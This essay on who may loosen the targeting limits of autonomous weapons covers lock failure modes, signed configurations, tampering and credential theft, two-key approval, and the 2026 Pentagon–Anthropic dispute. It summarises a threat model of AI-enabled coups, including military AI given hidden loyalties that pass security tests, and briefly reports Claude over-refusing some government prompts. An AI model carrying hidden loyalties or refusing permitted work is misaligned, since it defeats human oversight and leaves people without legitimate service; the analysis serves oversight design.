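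Authority can also move back up the chain of command. In June 2026, *America presses Israel to tighten rules of engagement in Lebanon* (Israel National News, 2026) reported that, under pressure from an ally, the United States, airstrikes in Lebanon that field commanders used to approve now needed approval from the chief of staff, and sometimes from politicians. Two months later, *'Even armed terrorists require approval before troops engage'* (Ben Kimon, 2026) described a similar change in Gaza, where troops kept the authority to act against immediate threats. The new rules also give a unit that does not want to wait more reason to call something an "immediate threat", although neither outlet reported that troops were misusing the term.

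### Four ways a lock fails

A lock can lose its effect in at least four ways, and in three of them the permission table looks the same as before. The examples in the right-hand column are invented.

| How the lock fails | What people do | Equivalent for the battalion's munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Formal delegation | A higher commander gives the decision to a lower one | The division lets battalions move the eastern edge themselves |
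| Exception that becomes standing | A temporary permission outlives its reason | Staff renew a one-day extension every morning for a month |
| Relabelling | A unit describes an ordinary case as one that needs no approval | An operator picks "self-defence" from a menu to open the edge |
| Approval without scrutiny | The approver agrees without checking | An officer at division clicks "approve" on every request |

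Formal delegation is the most honest of these, and it may well be right. MacFarland was closer to the war than Central Command. Delegation fails when the reason for the lock still applies and the new decision-maker doesn't know it. If the division drew the eastern edge to protect another unit's patrols, it should send the battalion the patrol routes along with the permission.

An exception becomes a standing rule when nobody has to decide whether to keep it. The Israeli order came within hours of a surprise attack, and more than a year later the rules were still much looser than before the attack. Commanders may have had good military reasons to keep them that way. Hospital staff also used an exception to open patient records nearly every day, until it became the ordinary procedure. Counting renewals would reveal this pattern, and after, say, the third renewal, the program could send the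 request to a more senior officer.

Relabelling is harder to detect because each record looks correct. A division might notice that the share of changes labelled "self-defence" had risen from one in ten to nine in ten while enemy attacks stayed level. It could also compare each claim with the positions of its own troops and the time since the last incoming fire. The program should only flag doubtful claims for review, because blocking every claim made far from the front would sometimes block a true one, as Bryant's gun trucks show.

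The AI systems that the Israeli military used to find targets in Gaza have raised the question of whether people approve targets without scrutinising them. According to a summary in Dawn, sources told the magazine +972 and its partner Local Call that in the first weeks of the war the army relied almost completely on Lavender, a program that marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The Israeli military has denied using AI to identify militants and says its analysts check targets independently. In *Speed, Scale and Disregard*, a study for the Norwegian Refugee Council, McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard (2026) warn more generally that AI can propose targets faster than people can validate them.

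In the queueing example, officers who cut their checks from 5 minutes to 2 reduced the mean wait from an hour to about 3 minutes. Their commander would see response times improve greatly, but couldn't tell from them whether the officers still read the requests. To find out, the division could add a few false requests with an obvious fault, such as an edge that runs through a village, and count how many the officers reject. The test requests would have to stay separate from the real weapons. The eight zeros that Minuteman crews allegedly used would be an extreme case, because everybody could pass that check.

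### The case for opening the lock

Keeping authority with senior commanders also gets people killed. Major Candace Valentine, a US military lawyer, argues this in the Marine Corps Gazette (2025) using a fictional captain who commands a missile base on a Japanese island. The base lost contact with headquarters two days ago. A fishing trawler offshore is jamming its radios, armed aircraft are passing overhead, and the marines are receiving threatening text messages. The captain has anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles but does not know whether he may use them.

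Valentine argues that US commanders were able to withhold authority in recent wars because their communications worked and there were few enemy ships or aircraft to shoot at. Neither would be true against China, so authority held only at a distant headquarters would be useless. Valentine therefore proposes "springing" authority, which higher commanders approve in advance and which takes effect under certain conditions, such as a sustained loss of communications or signs of an enemy attack. This resembles the expiring delegation for the battalion's eastern edge. Navies already plan some of their responses this way.

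Valentine answers three objections:

- **Junior officers lack experience.** Training and the conditions on the authority can make up for some of this.
- **Isolated units may act at cross purposes.** They may do so anyway if they have no instructions, and conditions written beforehand let the higher commander keep some control.
- **A captain might start a war.** Existing self-defence rules already carry that risk, and clear conditions might even restrain an officer who is too quick to see hostile intent.

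The answer on escalation is the weakest. It holds only if the new authority permits nothing beyond self-defence, in which case the captain gains clearer instructions but little extra power. If it permits more, the risk of escalation must rise. The enemy can also trigger one of the conditions by jamming the radios. Valentine suggests that the United States could reveal some of the conditional rules as a deterrent. An enemy who knew that jamming would allow the captain to fire missiles might hesitate, but one who wanted to provoke an incident would know from the same rules how to do so.

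A tight rule can also lead a unit to choose a worse option. Just Security's *Changes to Rules of Engagement Approval Levels and Civilian Casualties* gives the example of soldiers under fire from a warehouse who may not shell any building without the coalition commander's approval. The officer on the spot has no time to ask and sends in the infantry, which is lawful but may kill more soldiers and civilians than shelling would. Similarly, the battalion might fire ordinary artillery at the tank because its more precise munitions cannot cross the edge. But a higher headquarters usually has more drones and intelligence staff, and may know, for instance, that the enemy has been hiding civilians in buildings elsewhere to provoke a strike.

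Joint Staff J7 has seen rules of engagement lag behind a changing mission, which can endanger the mission and the troops. Jack Keane, a retired US general, told The Cipher Brief in 2017 that the campaign against Islamic State had become more effective because commanders no longer had to check with higher authorities before attacking.

These arguments are strongest where the lock protects against something the unit can see better than its headquarters can, as with the buildings in Mosul that were already rubble. They are much weaker for a limit with a political purpose, because a government's promise to keep weapons away from an ally's border still binds it when the radio fails. Valentine's argument also fits the documented cases less well than it might seem. Officials defended the changes of 2015, 2016 and 2025 by pointing to slow approval, and none said that commanders had lost contact.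 A second approval team might have reduced the delay.

### What software changes

With human crews, a looser rule spreads slowly. Headquarters sends a message, officers brief their units, and some people object, which munitions do not do. Philipps reported that pilots refused to drop weapons for Talon Anvil when they thought the risk to civilians was unreasonable, and that intelligence analysts argued with the cell over a secure phone line.

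A single edit could loosen the settings of every weapon in a division at once. Suppose the division lowers the confidence its munitions need before they attack, and this raises the share of non-targets they attack from 0.4 to 2 per cent, as in the earlier example. If the munitions together examine 2,000 non-targets a day, wrongful attacks rise from about 8 a day to 40. The officer who made the edit might see only one number change on a screen. Software companies often release an update to a few users first, and a division could similarly try a looser setting in one battalion for a few hours. A stricter setting should go to every weapon immediately.

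Software also makes it much easier to close a lock again. The American permissions of 2016 could cover one city block for a few hours, but somebody had to remember when they ended. A munition can return to the old value automatically. An order like the Israeli one of October 2023 could lapse after seven days unless a named commander renewed it. Commanders might renew it every week, but they would have to decide to do so each time.

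Restoring the old value when a temporary change expires can go wrong if changes overlap. Suppose that a munition normally needs 90 per cent confidence. At 09:00 the division lowers this to 80 until noon, and at 10:00 to 70 until 14:00. A badly designed program saves the value that each change replaces and restores it when that change expires. At noon it restores 90, ending the second permission two hours early. At 14:00 it restores 80, the value it saved at 10:00, and no later expiry corrects this, so the three-hour exception becomes permanent without anyone deciding that it should. The program should instead store the normal value and each temporary change separately, and work out the current value from those that have not expired.

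Short permissions also add to the queue. If the approval cell already receives 6 requests an hour and five battalions must each renew a permission every hour, it then receives 11. The mean wait rises from 10 minutes to 60, so a battalion that asks for a renewal half an hour before the deadline will probably lose its permission while the request is still waiting. After this happens a few times, its commander will ask for a permission that never expires.

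## Who holds the highest permissions, and can a lock be enforced?

A commander who asks for a permanent permission still accepts the lock, but a less patient one might have a technician change the value without permission. A table of permissions restrains commanders only if the weapon can distinguish authorised changes from unauthorised ones, usually through a signed configuration.

### How a signed configuration works

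A configuration is the file that holds a weapon's settings. Signing and checking it requires two very large, mathematically related numbers called keys. The office that issues the settings keeps the private key secret and uses it to calculate a signature for the file. The weapon carries the public key, which it can use to check that the signature belongs to exactly this file, but not to produce a new signature. If somebody changes a single digit of the file after it is signed, the check fails.

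In the invented case, a move of the eastern edge by 300 metres would go like this:

1. An officer at division approves the new edge, and the division's system signs the file, which also states the munitions it covers, a version number and an expiry time.
2. The battalion loads the file, which it can read but not alter.
3. Each munition checks the signature, whether the division may change this setting, whether the version is newer than its own, and whether the file has expired.
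4. If every check succeeds, the munition replaces the division's entry and recalculates the area in force. If any check fails, it keeps its old values and records the attempt.

An unsigned change fails at step 3, even if an operator types it in correctly and for a good reason. The version number matters because last week's file still has a genuine signature and may have allowed a larger area. The battalion has its own key, so it can sign a smaller area without asking anyone.

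A signature proves which key somebody used. It can't prove that the right person used it, or that the new edge avoids the village.

The munition must also be able to verify which public key belongs to the division. Normally a higher office vouches for the division's key by signing it, and a still higher office signs that office's key. The chain ends at a root key. The manufacturer builds the public half of this key into the weapon, and whoever controls the private half can appoint every other signer.

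### Possession, repairs and borrowed credentials

The locks meant to restrain the battalion are inside munitions that it stores, carries and launches, whereas a bank's customers cannot open up the bank's computer. People who hold a device and have enough time, tools and skill can often change what it does. Engineers can make tampering slow, expensive and easy to detect, which is roughly the protection against interference that the US directive on autonomous weapons requires. An enemy who recovers an unexploded munition has the same access as the battalion and perhaps more time.

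Maintenance may also provide a way around a lock, because the access technicians need to replace broken parts and reload software may let them change a munition's settings too. An army could send all such repairs to a depot. If one munition in ten needed this each month and was away for three weeks, the battalion would be missing nearly one of its twelve at any time. The battalion could manage without it, but no depot could handle such repairs for thousands of cheap drones that last a few flights each.

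Credentials also reach people who should not have them. Officers share log-ins on busy nights, and an enemy may overrun a command post with its computers switched on. Headquarters can cancel a stolen credential, but a munition that is out of contact won't receive the cancellation. If credentials expire every 24 hours, one stolen at a random moment works for 12 hours on average, and a battalion that loses its radio link at a random moment can sign changes for only that long on average. Longer-lasting credentials would extend both periods equally.

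Locks therefore work better against hasty changes than against determined ones. The operator in the opening case could no longer drag the edge outwards in a few seconds. Somebody would have to plan the change, find skilled help and risk leaving evidence. This probably stops most of the changes a division has to fear, but it does not prevent relabelling. If a unit described an ordinary request as self-defence, as Talon Anvil reportedly did, the change would still carry a valid signature.

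### Drones that units rebuild themselves

In Ukraine, soldiers expect to alter their drones. Many brigades run workshops where technicians change radio frequencies to get around jamming, fit other cameras and warheads, and load different flight software, some of it open source. The enemy's jamming can change within weeks, so a drone that only its factory could modify might be useless before it reached the front.

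US forces have moved in the same direction. In April 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Army to seek "right to repair" terms in its contracts so that soldiers would get better access to maintenance tools, software and technical data. That July he let colonels and Navy captains buy and test small drones, including 3D-printed prototypes. Some Army units, among them the 101st Airborne Division, were building their own drones that year.

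Most of these changes are to airframes, radios and payloads. It is much less clear how often units in either country alter the targeting limits of a weapon that selects its own targets, and a unit that did so would have little reason to make it public.

The US Air Force is also making autonomy software easier to replace, though so far only in development programmes. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* (2026) describes a government-owned set of standard interfaces that lets different companies' software fly the same aircraft. The Air Force validated the interfaces in February 2026 on several drones designed to accompany crewed fighters. In April, control of a Northrop Grumman test aircraft passed among three companies' programs during a three-hour flight, while the aircraft kept manoeuvring.

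Such a switch could remove a lock. If the permitted area is stored inside one company's program, the next program may hold a different area or none. The settings would have to be stored in the part that the government owns, where they would constrain every program. The Lieber Institute notes that the pace of updates sent by radio also makes it harder to keep auditable records current. A signed file should therefore specify the software version for which the division approved it.

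An army could let the battalion change the radios, batteries and airframes of its munitions and protect only a small module that holds the targeting limits. But changes to other parts can make those limits less effective. If the battalion fits a cheaper camera, the munition confuses tractors with tanks more often, even though the signed threshold is still 90 per cent. The module would need to check whether the camera is approved and apply tighter limits if it is not.

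A drone that the battalion builds from scratch has no such module unless somebody supplies one. The battalion is in effect the drone's manufacturer and holds its root key. The division would have to control the drone through orders, or by restricting the supply of a part that the battalion can't easily make, much as a brigade controls how long a minefield stays active by issuing only 4-hour shells. If a weapon's software could change its own settings, permissions by echelon could not be enforced, whoever held the keys.

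### Who can loosen everything?

Locks restrain subordinates, but the holder of the highest permission can loosen the outermost limit for everyone, and the holder of the root key can replace the people who set the limits at lower levels.

American policy already works a little like this. The deputy secretary approved the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, which is the Pentagon's own document. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, compared it with the 2012 version, whose drafting he had led. The revision added geographic bounds to the existing limit on time, but it loosened other limits. Testing once had to "ensure" that a weapon would work as expected, and now has to "provide sufficient confidence" that it will. Automatic defences for a base no longer need people beside them who could shut them down by hand. No field commander could have blocked these changes, although any of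 them could still post a soldier beside a launcher to shut it down if necessary.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that one person or a very small group could use AI far more capable than today's to seize power, even in an established democracy. They point out that even dictators now rely on others, because military force requires personnel and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. A leader who replaced soldiers with AI systems loyal only to that leader would no longer need their support. Alternatively, the head of an AI project might give military robots a hidden loyalty that passes security tests and takes effect after deployment, or a few officials might keep the most powerful systems to themselves.

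This is awkward for a permission system, which is meant to keep weapons under the control of the chain of command. If it worked perfectly, it would stop subordinates from disobeying as well as from making mistakes, and some of that disobedience protects the public.

The restrict-only rule preserves part of the protection. Munitions may attack only where every echelon's entry allows it, so a minister who added the capital to the permitted area could not make a division's munitions attack there by that change alone. The division's commander could ground them by entering an empty area. The minister could dismiss the commander, but would then have to find a willing replacement while other officers watched. That check disappears if the holder of the root key can quietly delete a lower commander's entry or sign a new one in the commander's name. To keep the check, an army should let only an echelon's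 commander or a named successor remove that echelon's restriction, and should tell the other commanders when a restriction is removed.

The coup argument is weaker for the battalion's munitions than for the systems Davidson and colleagues have in mind, which surpass top human experts in fields such as strategic planning and cyber offence. Twelve loitering munitions cannot hold a city or run a ministry. The argument matters more for a country that puts most of its firepower into autonomous weapons and places them all under one root key.

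Davidson and colleagues advise governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. This limits the damage if one company's AI has a hidden loyalty, because the other companies' weapons would not share it. But it gives little protection against a head of state who holds the root key for all the weapons.

### Two keys, two offices or a law

An army could require two people to approve any loosening of the outermost limits. The usual objection is that a second approval delays a lawful order. The length of the delay depends on how many people can give that approval.

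In an invented example, each office with a key takes 10 minutes on average to answer, and the answer is equally likely to arrive in any minute of the wait. Each office approves every proper request, but also approves one improper request in 20. The offices receive the request at the same time and judge it independently.

| Who must approve | Mean wait for a proper request | Improper requests that succeed |
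|---|---|---|
| One office | 10 minutes | 5% |
| Both of two offices | 15 minutes | 0.25% |
| Any two of three offices | 8.3 minutes | 0.7% |

With three offices, the first approval arrives after an average of 10/3 minutes, and the second 10/2 minutes later. Requiring two approvals out of three is therefore slightly faster than asking one office alone, and lets through about a seventh as many improper requests. Approval is slower when all three offices must approve, or when offices are asked one after another, which would take 20 minutes for two offices.

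The figures for abuse are much less reliable than those for delay because they assume that the offices judge independently. If one president appoints all three officials for their loyalty, they may approve the same improper requests, and the last figure in the table rises towards 5 per cent. A third key also gives an enemy one more office to deceive.

Splitting custody between military and civilian offices is meant to make the judgments more independent. The United States did this with nuclear weapons after the Second World War, when a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, held the weapons and the armed forces held the bombers. During the 1950s, presidents transferred more and more of the weapons to the military, largely out of concern that the forces could not respond quickly enough to an attack. Coded locks called permissive action links later restored some central control without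 returning the weapons to civilian custody.

A second office could send its signed file by radio, so the remaining delay would be the time its officials need to understand the request. Officials with little military knowledge may approve whatever they receive, or refuse because they fear blame. It also matters whom they answer to. The US defense secretary is already a civilian, so a second civilian office inside the Pentagon would add a signature but little independence. An office in another department, or one that answers to the legislature, would add more independence and more delay.

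A limit fixed by statute is the hardest for a minister to loosen. A law might forbid autonomous attacks on people inside the country's own borders. Changing it would normally take months, so statute suits only limits that no lawful order should ever need to cross. It would be a bad way to set the edge of a battalion's square, or any other limit that a surprise invasion might make unworkable. Somebody must still write the statutory limit into the root configuration before it can stop a munition, but an officer who refuses to sign an illegal change can at least cite the law.

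The delay from extra approvals is tolerable if they are required only for loosening the few limits at the top. For emergencies, the approving offices could sign a conditional delegation beforehand, though a plotter could steal the signed file. The extra approvals would not delay the battalion under missile fire, because its two confidence thresholds would already lie inside the outer limits.

### A company as the holder of a lock

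Some of a weapon's limits may come from the company that supplies its software. In 2026, a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, led two courts to consider whether a supplier may set such limits and what a defense secretary may do to a supplier that insists on them.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the negotiations. US defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two bans, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible. Hegseth called its concerns "understandable",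 but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 27 February 2026 to agree, and it refused.

The restrictions were terms in a contract, and Anthropic had no technical lock to enforce them. According to the California court, it could not see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model after delivery. Training is closer to a lock, because it shapes what each new model will do. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts, and Anthropic then worked with the government to fix the problem.

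One episode resembles a request for withheld authority. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Michael described this as an approval role in the operational chain. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policies. If such a call were required, a commander would have to wait for the company as a battalion waits for division, with less reason to expect that the person answering understood the battle.

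On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. In early March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge him in two courts.

| | California court, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2011 law on military systems | A 2018 law on government purchasing |
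| What it covers, as the court read it | Covert sabotage by an adversary | Control of a product by any person, whatever the motive |
| Free speech | The government unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism | The refusal of a contract term was the reason, not the company's speech |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

The D.C. Circuit appeals court accepted that Anthropic meant well. It answered the argument that the company had no remote off switch by saying that the Pentagon would need new versions, which Anthropic would train, and could not rely on AI systems "trapped in amber", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) summarises the majority's view that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute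 could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the 2018 law concerns subversive acts carried out by deception. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) also favours this reading. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, had supported Anthropic in court.

The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest, because they apply laws that define the risk differently. Bot Mutiny reports that the appeals court had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower law. The courts do disagree about why the government acted.

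On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. Until it does, the designation under the 2018 law stands.

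#### What the case says about restraining a minister

The California case is also a rare public test of whether split custody and statutory limits can constrain the head of a department. The 2011 law requires the secretary to find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and to tell Congress which alternatives the department considered. The department's own regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

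The California court found that the secretary had asserted that no lesser measure would do, but that the record contained no discussion of lesser measures. There was none in the six notices to Congress either. Michael, who was also negotiating with Anthropic, wrote the risk assessment in place of the intelligence official, so the second check in effect came from one side of the dispute. The day after the designation became final, he emailed the company that they were "very close" to a deal.

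The court enforced the statutory limit, but its ruling came almost six months after the designation, and the designation under the other law survived. Although a court can restore a contract after that long, it cannot undo a strike, so a second key for a weapon's outer limits would have to block the change in the software until the right office had signed. The software would also have to be able to identify that office.

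#### Should a supplier be able to limit a military's settings?

Voters can remove a government but not a company's board. On this view, Congress and the courts decide what is lawful, commanders decide what is necessary, and a supplier that disagrees can decline the contract. Thayer, who also filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty. A commander with software from five companies might have to remember five sets of restrictions. The coup argument also counts against companies, because *AI-enabled coups* lists the leaders of AI projects among the people most likely to attempt one.

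One argument for letting the company set limits is that it knows its product. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the proposed limits came from knowledge of how the models behave and fail. A munition's manufacturer gives a similar warning when it says that nobody has tested the weapon on lorries. An openly stated restriction also gives the buyer a fair choice between accepting it and going elsewhere. Lawfare, a website on national security law, observes that the government "doesn't need extraordinary powers to break up with a vendor". If the law has fallen behind the technology, or a minister holds every key, a supplier's refusal may be one of the few checks left.

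Of Anthropic's two restrictions, the one on autonomous warfare depends more on that knowledge. Tests can largely answer whether Claude is reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and the answer may change with the next model. Whether a government should conduct mass surveillance that existing law permits is a political question on which Anthropic's engineers have no special authority, though the company may still refuse to take part.

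The timing of the limit also matters. If the company states a restriction before delivery, and the army can read and test it, commanders remain free to plan around it or buy something else. If the company could change the limit or withhold an exception during an operation, it would hold a place in the chain of command that no government gave it. The Pentagon at first said it feared this kind of interference, but later told the California court that access to deployed models was not its true concern, and pointed instead to the risk of a subverted update.

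A government could therefore accept limits fixed at delivery, refuse any that the supplier can alter afterwards, and test each new version before installing it. It would also need a second supplier, which the Air Force's standard interfaces should make easier to use. If the maker of the battalion's munitions did not include people among the permitted types of target, neither the division nor the minister could add them. An army that wanted to target people would have to persuade the maker or buy a different munition.
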